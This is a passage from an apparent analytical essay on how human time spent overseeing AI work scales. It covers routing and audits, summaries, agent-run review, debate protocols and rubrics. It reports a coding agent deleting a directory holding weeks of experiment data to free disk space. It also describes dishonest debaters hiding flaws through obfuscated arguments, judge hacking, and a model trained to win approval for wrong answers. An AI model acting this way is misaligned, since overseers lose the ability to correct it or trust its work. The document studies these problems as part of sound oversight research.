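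Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did not significantly increase false positives. The latest results cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial shows that the rate with AI was not worse by more than the 20% margin it had set. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from routing and how much from the AI's marks on the images.

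### Stable images and changing AI work

Mammography suits routing unusually well. Fewer than one exam in 100 shows cancer, so there are plenty of clear cases. The images and the disease change slowly, so a threshold that works this year will probably work next year. Many missed cancers are eventually found without an audit, when the patient develops symptoms or has the next screening.

Even so, the trial took almost five years from enrolling its first patients in April 2021 to publishing its interval cancer results in January 2026. AI developers release new models every few months, and each one may make different mistakes and express confidence differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that a threshold for passing cases to people has to be calibrated on the agent's own output. If a threshold tuned on one model is kept for the next, too many of the new model's errors may be accepted,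 or people may be sent work that no longer needs them.

The expert time needed to recalibrate depends on the task. The questions about patient records have fixed answers, so experts can write the answer key once and use it for every new model. Contracts and programs have no such key, so experts have to judge each new model's output. If each judgment takes 109 minutes, as it did for OpenAI's graders, a calibration set of 750 pieces would take about 1,360 expert hours per model. A company that routes hundreds of thousands of cases could easily afford this, but for a specialized task with a few hundred cases a year, reviewing everything would be cheaper.

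### Confident errors and the cost of random audits

When the AI's confidence determines which cases go to people, they can't correct the errors it makes with high confidence. In the DeepMind study, the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people and about 125 were among the 1,638 it decided itself, so more than half of its errors never reached a person. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been 93.5%. Sending people a smaller share of the work makes this problem worse unless the AI's confidence also becomes a better indicator of which answers are right.

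The usual safeguard is to send people a random sample of the accepted cases as well. If they audit a share r of those cases and each audit takes u minutes, the average expert time per judgment becomes

s·t + (1 − s)·r·u

Auditing 300 accepted cases takes 545 expert hours at 109 minutes each. If all 300 are correct, the audit is enough to show an error rate below 1%. It adds about three minutes per case when there are 10,000 accepted cases, and 33 minutes when there are 1,000. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time, so a larger sample may be needed to show that a good system's error rate is below 1%. If a new model arrives every three months, four such audits a year take about 2,200 hours for a single type of work.

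Audits can estimate how common confident errors are, but they remove very few of them. Auditing 5% of the accepted sentences in the DeepMind study would have meant checking 82 sentences and finding about six of the 125 errors. The operator could respond by raising the threshold, which would send more cases to people. Rare but serious faults are harder to detect. If one accepted case in 1,000 has such a fault, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a faulty case.

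Auditors also have to be more accurate than the AI on the cases where its confidence is high, which is much harder than being more accurate where its confidence is low. On the accepted sentences, the public raters' majority verdicts were wrong about 18% of the time, compared with about 8% for the AI. If these raters had done the audit, most of the AI errors they reported would have been their own mistakes. Jain and colleagues could count the AI's errors only because three trained raters had already checked every sentence.

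## Summaries of long outputs and what they leave out

The cases routed to people are often long. An AI agent's record of its work can run to hundreds of steps, and the reviewer has to understand the whole record before judging any part of it. A summary can shorten the reading. If its length stays fixed as records get longer, reading time stops growing with task length, and the reviewer no longer needs a better assistant every few months to keep up. But a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss any fault it leaves out.

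### Summarizing in levels

To summarize a very long text, a model splits it into parts and summarizes each one. It then joins those summaries and summarizes the combined text, repeating this until one short summary is left. If each level shortens the text tenfold, 100,000 words become 10,000 after one level, 1,000 after two and 100 after three. A million words need a fourth level, but the reviewer still reads only 100 words. To check the final summary, the reviewer can compare it with a few parts of the original.

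In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried this method on novels. They wanted to train a version of GPT-3 on human judgments of book summaries, but the books averaged more than 100,000 words, and a person needed over 12 hours to read one and over an hour to summarize it. So they had people work on one step at a time, writing or comparing summaries of either a short passage or several earlier summaries. Summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as one step, so the time people spent on about 100,000 steps would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

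To test the finished model, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as human summaries sometimes did, but on average the model did much worse than people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from level to level. The people who judged the higher levels saw only the summaries below, so they could not tell what those had left out or got wrong. A reviewer who reads only the top summary still cannot tell what it leaves out or gets wrong, even though models have improved enormously since GPT-3.

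### What is left after three levels

Suppose each level of summary keeps 95% of the facts that matter for the reviewer's judgment. Three levels then keep 0.95³, or about 86%, and four keep 81%. To keep 95% after three levels, each level has to keep 98.3%. A record ten times longer needs one more level, which leaves the reviewer's reading time unchanged but loses another 5% of the important facts that remain.

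The real loss may be larger. A 100-word summary has room for perhaps ten facts, so if the number of important facts grows with the length of the record, even a perfect model has to drop most of them from a long record. Summaries can also miss information that is spread across many parts. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds slowly in a novel, where each sign is too minor for a chapter summary but together they form a major theme. Similarly, an agent could make many small changes to a program that each look harmless but together make it insecure.

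### Invented, distorted and missing content

Some summaries describe things that never happened. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) covers three commercial AI products that write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Two of them described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations.

Other summaries distort what the source says. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. OpenAI's model, which had the passage but not the rest of the chapter, summarized it as a proposal of marriage.

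A summary can leave out important material even if every sentence in it is true. The best summary that OpenAI's strongest model wrote of Barack Obama's memoir starts with his election in 2008. It leaves out the childhood, marriage and early career that the best human summary covers, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that they are missing.

A reviewer can check for invented or distorted content by taking a sentence in the summary and looking for the source passage that supports it. To find an omission, the reviewer has to already know what should be there or read the source. In Lijo's model of checking time, every further minute of review gives some chance of finding a fault, but more time spent on the summary alone won't reveal a fact it leaves out.

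Invented content is common in the summaries that agents write for themselves. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to process, a model replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 26,881 entries in such summaries and found no source for up to 17.9% of them. The unsourced share was 3.4% for exact details such as names and numbers but 67.7% for unfinished tasks. These figures may overstate the problem, because the researchers did not count the user's original instructions as a source.

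In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analyzed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. For instance, a user asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title it had found. When a program deleted the entries without a source, the share of tasks that agents solved on all three attempts rose by 2 to 9 percentage points, but deleting entries can't restore what the summary left out.

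### What checking against the source costs

Suppose a record takes 12 hours to read, like one of OpenAI's novels, and contains 50 important facts. A two-page summary includes 43 of them and omits seven, or 14%. Reading the summary takes five minutes. If every statement links to its source and each check takes 30 seconds, checking all 43 takes about 22 more minutes. The reviewer can then be fairly sure that the summary contains nothing invented or distorted, but has found none of the seven missing facts.

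The reviewer looks for the seven missing facts by reading a random 5% of the record, which takes 36 minutes and gives a 30% chance of finding at least one. The whole review then takes about an hour instead of 12. But finding half of the missing facts this way would require reading half of the record, which takes six hours. Most of the time saved is lost if the judgment has to be as accurate as one based on the full record.

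Spot checks are more useful for measuring how much a model's summaries usually omit. If a team reads 5% of each of 100 similar records, it will see about 250 important facts, enough to estimate the omission rate to within about four percentage points. That takes 60 hours, but the team only has to do it once for each new model.

### Asking an AI judge what is missing

A second AI system can read the whole source in seconds, so it could look for omissions for the reviewer. AI judges already check clinical notes this way. They most need to find omissions, which made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written notes in three published human audits.

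Fox and colleagues created pairs of notes that differed only in one planted error and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Eight versions of the judge, all using GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, were right 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. In practice, a judge sees a single note, with no perfect copy for comparison. When tested this way, the version that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, which is no better than chance. A Gemini model did somewhat better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and at most 4% of the complete ones.

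Physicians miss most errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and omissions don't seem harder for them to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* likewise reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Messages to patients are usually short, so length alone can't explain why people miss errors.

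The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. They could then check for one particular fact at a time instead of judging whether anything was missing. A single prompt that combined both steps caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A method that separated the steps caught 24.6%, wrongly flagged 2.7%, and named the missing fact.

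If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the method with separate steps would flag about 71 notes, 49 of them correctly. A physician could check those quickly, since each flag names a fact to look for. But the method would miss about 151 notes with omissions. It costs at most 45 cents per note, so the main obstacle to using it is accuracy.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a similar tool for lawyers. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines. A model lists the facts in the transcript, with the page and line for each, and marks whether the summary covers each one fully, partly or not at all. The tool also checks whether the summary's citations support its claims. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy,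 but the cited passage gives the amount without saying that the policy is for life insurance.

Farzi and colleagues did not test whether the tool saves lawyers time. A model also generates the tool's list of missing facts, so any fact the model misses won't appear there. A transcript of that length contains many facts that a good summary should leave out, so the lawyer still has to decide which omissions matter.

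### People checking a computer-using agent

Reviewers of AI agents usually see a list of the agent's steps, a summary or both. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using these. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser. Its display lists each step, with screenshots and a summary of each group of steps.

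One task in the initial study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

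The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between displays and each display had only about 23 judgments of wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an outline of sensible steps can fail to show that the agent carried one out badly.

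The last study compared the original display with a redesign that listed requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant step. Participants used each display for four tasks, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones.

| | Original display | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per task | 233 s | 221 s |
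| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of wrong answers caught, calculated from the published averages, show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people no longer rejecting correct answers. The redesign did not reduce missed errors, and it made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. One likely reason is that it put a green check mark next to every requirement the agent's record listed as met, whether or not the agent had met it.

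The study had too few participants to estimate the differences in time and confidence precisely. If the estimates are accurate, the redesign reduced the time per task by 5%, which offsets about two weeks of growth when task length doubles every six months. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would be far less practical for work that takes days.

### Finding failures in long agent records

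A summary that identified where a run went wrong would save the reviewer a lot of searching, but models often can't find the mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in AI agents' runs, then asked six models to find it. The runs averaged about 30 steps and the longest had 200. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The models were better at recognizing that a run had failed than at locating the mistake, though each tended either to flag good runs or to miss failures.

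The six models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are no longer the strongest available. Specialized training may help more than general ability, since a small model that the researchers trained to locate mistakes did so better than all six. When this small model chose among several attempts by an agent, the success rate on one benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, so some of the gain needs no human time.

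Checking only the final result can miss serious damage done along the way. In one run that passed its tests, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory to make room. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. A summary saying that the agent freed some space and built the project would be true, but it would omit the loss of the experiment, which the owner most needed to know about.

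An assistant can select and organize excerpts from the record instead of summarizing it in prose. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that groups related actions and links each item to its source. They gave eight models either this organized evidence or the original material. In one experiment, the researchers had changed the behavior of software projects in ways that the existing tests didn't detect. In another, they cut off real coding sessions just before the user objected to something, and the models had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention and the evidence for it.

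On the real sessions, having a program organize the evidence raised all three scores for seven of the eight models, but no score exceeded 0.61 out of a possible 1. Even with this help, the models missed many of the decisions or the evidence for them. The scores don't measure how much time the organized evidence would save a human reviewer.

### When links to the source help

The best direct comparison of summaries with pointers to the source is an experiment by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), reported in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They asked 206 law students to read three complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) and answer questions about them. They randomly assigned the students to work unaided, with an AI summary, with AI highlighting of the text, or with both.

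Students with highlighting took an average of 941 seconds, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by those without help. Summaries saved no time. Students who had both were faster than the unaided group but slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for the second difference is weak. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. Students with highlighting were just as likely to scroll to the end of the documents, so they don't seem to have saved time by skipping the text that wasn't highlighted.

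The summaries were only one sentence long, and the questions were about details such as the state in which a company had an address. A student who knew that the case was about debt collection still had to search for the address. The experiment therefore shows that a summary saves little time when the judgment depends on details it leaves out, but it doesn't show that longer summaries are useless. Two attorneys had rated every summary good enough to publish, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a summary is wrong.

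Darker highlighting marked the words that had more influence on the AI's summary, so it also pointed to the summary's sources. *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, used the same highlighting to help legal experts check AI summaries. Nielsen and colleagues report that it cut the time per document from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. Only two experts took part, and the study did not measure their accuracy.

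Pointers are useful only if they are good. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) found that good highlighting could cut decision time by 44% at the same accuracy, but bad highlighting could make people less accurate.

A summary with links to its source is better than a plain one when the reviewer has to confirm particular statements and the links reliably lead to the right passages. In the trial by Worledge and colleagues, the court assistant made this kind of checking faster and more accurate. A plain summary may be enough for a reviewer who only needs to decide which record to open first. To help reviewers find omissions, the links have to go from the source to the summary, starting with a list of the source's important facts that shows where the summary covers each one and which ones it leaves out.

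## Debate between AI systems as a way to shorten human checking

A reviewer who relies on summaries or critiques cannot be sure that they include every fault. Debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, is an attempt to solve this problem. One AI system defends a piece of work, and a second, rewarded only if it wins, attacks it. If the second system is able to find any fault that exists and reports none, the reviewer has good grounds to approve the work without reading most of it. Human effort grows in proportion to the task in Liang's model, but the theory of debate is the strongest argument that it could grow far more slowly.

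### Checking one step in a million

Suppose an AI system adds up a million receipts. The defender writes down the running total after every receipt. The challenger points to one line, where a receipt for $40 takes the total from $5,120 to $5,170. The judge checks that one addition and rules against the defender. If the final total is wrong, at least one addition must be wrong, so the challenger has a line to point to. If the defender made no mistakes, there is no such line. With this method, known as cross-examination, the judge does a single addition however many receipts there are.

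Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. They consider a yes-or-no question f about an input of n bits. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and they take turns writing messages of any length. The judge reads some bits of the input and the messages, choosing each bit based on those already read, and then decides. The *debate query complexity* of f is the smallest number of bits the judge can read such that the debater with the true answer can win against any opponent.

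Any computation can be broken into gates, simple steps that each turn two bits into one. If a computation has s gates, the debate query complexity is at most

log₂(s) + 3

The proof again uses cross-examination. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names one gate. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The challenger wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if the gate is the last one and its output contradicts the defender's answer. A defender with the true answer can't lose if they fill in every gate correctly. If the defender's answer is false, the challenger can win by naming the last gate when its output contradicts that answer. Otherwise, some gate's output is wrong, and the challenger can win by naming the first wrong gate, because its inputs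 are correct and its output can't follow from them.

For a computation of a million steps, log₂(s) is about 20, so the judge reads 23 bits. For a billion steps, the judge reads 33 bits, so a thousandfold increase in the work increases the reading by 43%. If review time followed the same curve, its growth exponent b would be about 0.05 over this range instead of 1.

The paper's conclusion mentions "only around 20 queries" for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. About 20 is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input, because a judge who reads ℓ bits can choose among at most 2^ℓ places to look. The upper bound depends on the number of steps in the computation, and is 43 queries for a trillion steps on the same input.

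The main theorem is that debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems that need a number of queries proportional to log n, where "efficiently" means that the length of the debate and the judge's computing time grow no faster than some fixed power of n. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which roughly contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. To prove one direction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with any efficient debate and have the defender also write out the judge's calculation of the verdict. The challenger then points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. In the other direction, a judge who makes so few queries can only ever look at a limited number of places in the debate, so the debate can be trimmed to a reasonable length.

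### From bits to expert hours

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about a pull request might go. A challenger claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system traces the function step by step and gets the right value. The challenger disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs.

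Debate would save hours of reading, but the theory assumes that the judge can check each step on its own. In a contract, the smallest disputed claim may be that a clause is reasonable, and a lawyer may have to read much of the contract to judge that.

The theory also assumes that every query takes the judge the same amount of time. Suppose the challenger halves the disputed part of the work in each round, and the judge needs ten minutes to follow a round. Work with a thousand parts takes ten rounds, or 100 minutes, almost as long as the 109 minutes OpenAI's graders spent on a full review. Work a thousand times longer takes only twice as long to judge, or 200 minutes. But the time grows faster if rounds are also harder to follow in longer work, because the judge has to understand more of the surrounding material.

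In cross-examination, the verdict depends on a single step, so a judge who misjudges 10% of disputed steps can get 10% of verdicts wrong. A majority vote of three such judges would reduce that to 2.8% if their mistakes were independent, but would take three times as many hours. Voting helps much less if the debaters learn which steps people tend to misjudge and steer the dispute toward them, a problem known as judge hacking.

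Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts. In their proofs, they also assume both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always finds the wrong step, but real systems may miss it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described a way for a dishonest debater to exploit this limit. The debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find its factors. As evidence for its claim, the debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The challenger knows at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. The debater divides whichever range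 the challenger picks into ten more, and as this repeats, the challenger will almost certainly end up at a true claim and lose.

This is an *obfuscated argument*, which both debaters can know is flawed although neither can find the flaw. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone designing them. In a long piece of AI work, a challenger might have strong evidence that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which of ten thousand steps is wrong. A judge who took that failure as proof that the work was sound would approve work with a serious fault.

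An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the defender write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. A person may need to check only one step, but the AI systems have to work through the whole argument, which usually takes too much computation.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, the second system no longer has to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim. The prover earns a reward for each error it finds in the estimates if it also predicted the error's direction. The available rewards grow each round,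 so catching a dishonest estimator late makes up for earlier losses.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to about one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

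The guarantee holds only if an honest prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a drug is judged to work if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead requires all of 99 subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 99.

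The stability condition is hard to meet for software, because a single fault can stop people reading their email. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover provide many overlapping tests, so that the argument for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's work even when it is correct. Rejecting correct work is safer than accepting bad work, but an expert then has to review the rejected work.

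The number of subclaims per round must also be small, because the proven limit on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim. The guarantee is only that the prover in a suitably trained pair of systems answers nearly all questions correctly, so any particular answer could still be wrong. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. The July 2026 revision corrected the error.

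### A protocol that measures how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each individual question in the same class of problems. The defender breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger calculates ρ for this argument, and the defender loses at once if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most, and the defender has to break that one down. After d levels, a person judges the final subclaim. The challenger needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not where the flaw is.

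If the original claim is false, each run has a probability of at least 1/ρ^d of exposing it, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, 99 subclaims at every level and ρ equal to 4, the complete argument contains about 970,000 final claims, and one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 runs give at least a 95% chance. People judge one final claim per run, which takes about 16 hours in total at five minutes per claim.

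Adding a level makes the argument 99 times larger but only quadruples the number of human checks. If task length grows with the size of the argument, b is about 0.3. With tasks doubling every six months, assistance would have to halve review time every 20 months, rather than every six, to keep review hours constant. Liang's model rules out this kind of growth in effort, which is between constant and linear. However, the slower growth depends entirely on stability. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the number of checks grows in proportion to the size of the argument.

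Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for verdicts. In the three-level example, any such protocol that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 verdicts, counting both the challenger's queries and the judge's. A challenger that could accurately predict human verdicts might therefore do most of the checking itself and show a person only the flaw it found.

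### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments used stories that the judges could not read in full. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. A 2024 study by Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters, which could quote from the text hidden from the judge. Some of that gain probably came from showing the judge the relevant passage, which a citation could also do. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, a single pair of opposing write-ups did not significantly help the raters.

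Two recent studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were skeptical. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, with citations, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as 3D-printed organs, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5.

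| Study and format | Judgments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

An opponent helps mainly by protecting judges from a persuasive adviser who is wrong. When judges in the COVID-19 study started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued against it, only 49% still held it at the end. In the study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

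Consultancy is a weak standard of comparison because an AI system in real use is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, found that it is hard to give useful help to judges who can already see the answer of a mostly correct AI. The 16-point gain from debate in the table also started below chance. Two other groups in the same study, which read debates before discussing them, gained 11 and 4 points, neither statistically significant. When all three groups are pooled, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is still not far above chance.

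Tasks in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes on average across both formats. At that pace, 100 debates take about 18 hours and produce seven more correct verdicts, or one extra correct verdict per 2.7 hours of human time. Routing in the fact-checking study took less than half an hour per correction, though the claims were different and people saw only the cases where the AI was unsure.

The debates in Carro and colleagues' study were much shorter. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in two or three minutes. Some participants then discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%. A majority vote of three people's separate verdicts was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, compared with 43.1% before it, but each decision takes three people's time.

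These studies don't test the theory's central prediction, that debate saves work because the judge assesses only one small part of a very long argument. The judges in these studies read entire debates about short claims. They were also members of the public, so the results don't show how many hours debate would save an expert.

### Shorter debates and AI judges

Human reviewers may be able to save time by skipping the later rounds of a debate, if they respond to debates the way AI judges do. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges to test debates about programs and logic puzzles. Debate made the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairs of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.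 Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

Limiting the length of critiques can also keep the critic from winning unfairly. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle fault.

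AI systems judged these debates, so the judgments took no human time. But debate doesn't help every AI judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who replaced human judges with AI would still need the expert audits that routing requires.

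## Rubrics that experts write once and models apply many times

An expert can write a rubric once and a model can use it for many judgments, whereas a person's effort in a debate settles only one dispute. Each criterion describes something a good answer must contain or avoid, such as "tells the parent to go to an emergency room", and is worth points. The model scores every output, and people audit a sample of the scores. Rubrics are written in ordinary language, unlike formal specifications, so the model has to interpret them.

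### When a rubric saves time

Suppose an expert needs F minutes to write and test a rubric, a model scores N outputs with it, and audits add an average of v minutes per output. The expert time per judgment is

F/N + v

A rubric that takes F minutes to write saves time once the number of outputs exceeds F/(R − v), where R is the minutes a direct review takes and v is the average minutes people still spend on each output when a model applies the rubric. OpenAI's graders needed 109 minutes per review. If a rubric for such a task takes six hours to write and people fully review 5% of the outputs, v is about 5.5 minutes and the rubric saves time from the fourth output onward.

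| Outputs scored with one rubric (N) | Expert minutes per judgment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 365 |
| 4 | 95 |
| 10 | 41 |
| 70 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 6 |

Using the rubric on 70 outputs cuts expert time by 90%. If accuracy holds, that offsets about 20 months of growth when task length doubles every six months, compared with less than three months for the court assistant. But if rubrics for longer tasks take proportionally longer to write and audit, expert time per judgment still doubles whenever task length does. It would stay constant only if, every six months, the number of outputs per rubric doubled and the share audited halved.

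A developer who tests many models on the same tasks can use each rubric many times. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a public test that any developer can reuse. A company that receives one contract would use its rubric only once, so its lawyer would finish sooner by reading the contract than by writing a rubric for it. Pull requests for an email program would also need a new rubric each time, because each has its own purpose.

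### A study with 20 clinicians

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of what rubrics cost. The study covers Hyperscribe, a system that turns recordings of medical visits into updates to the patient's chart. Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the work. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote the criteria, usually about five. A rubric passed only if a model applied it three times and scored the best note above the worst each time. A little over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed.

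The 20 clinicians spent 919 hours and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each accepted rubric took an average of 17.7 minutes, including time spent on rubrics that failed, and cost $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for about two cents each.

The study used two clinicians' rubrics for each of 823 cases and scored ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. Each rubric therefore scored 70 notes, which makes F/N about 15 seconds. Dividing all 919 hours by the 57,610 notes gives a higher figure, 57 seconds per note, because every case had two rubrics and many accepted rubrics went unused. If a clinician needed five minutes to judge a note directly, judging all the notes once would take about 4,800 hours. These figures exclude continuing audits, so v would have to be added.

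Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of rubric by ranking each case's ten notes by score and measuring how well the rankings matched. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

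In the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did, partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other less than before. The notes had improved, which raised the median score from about 84% to 95% and left little difference between them to rank. o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and the same rubrics scored all seven versions, so the change must have come from the notes, although Shah and colleagues think that the model-written rubrics also improved. Even a tau of 0.46 means that two rubrics put only about 73% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

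### Rubrics that go out of date

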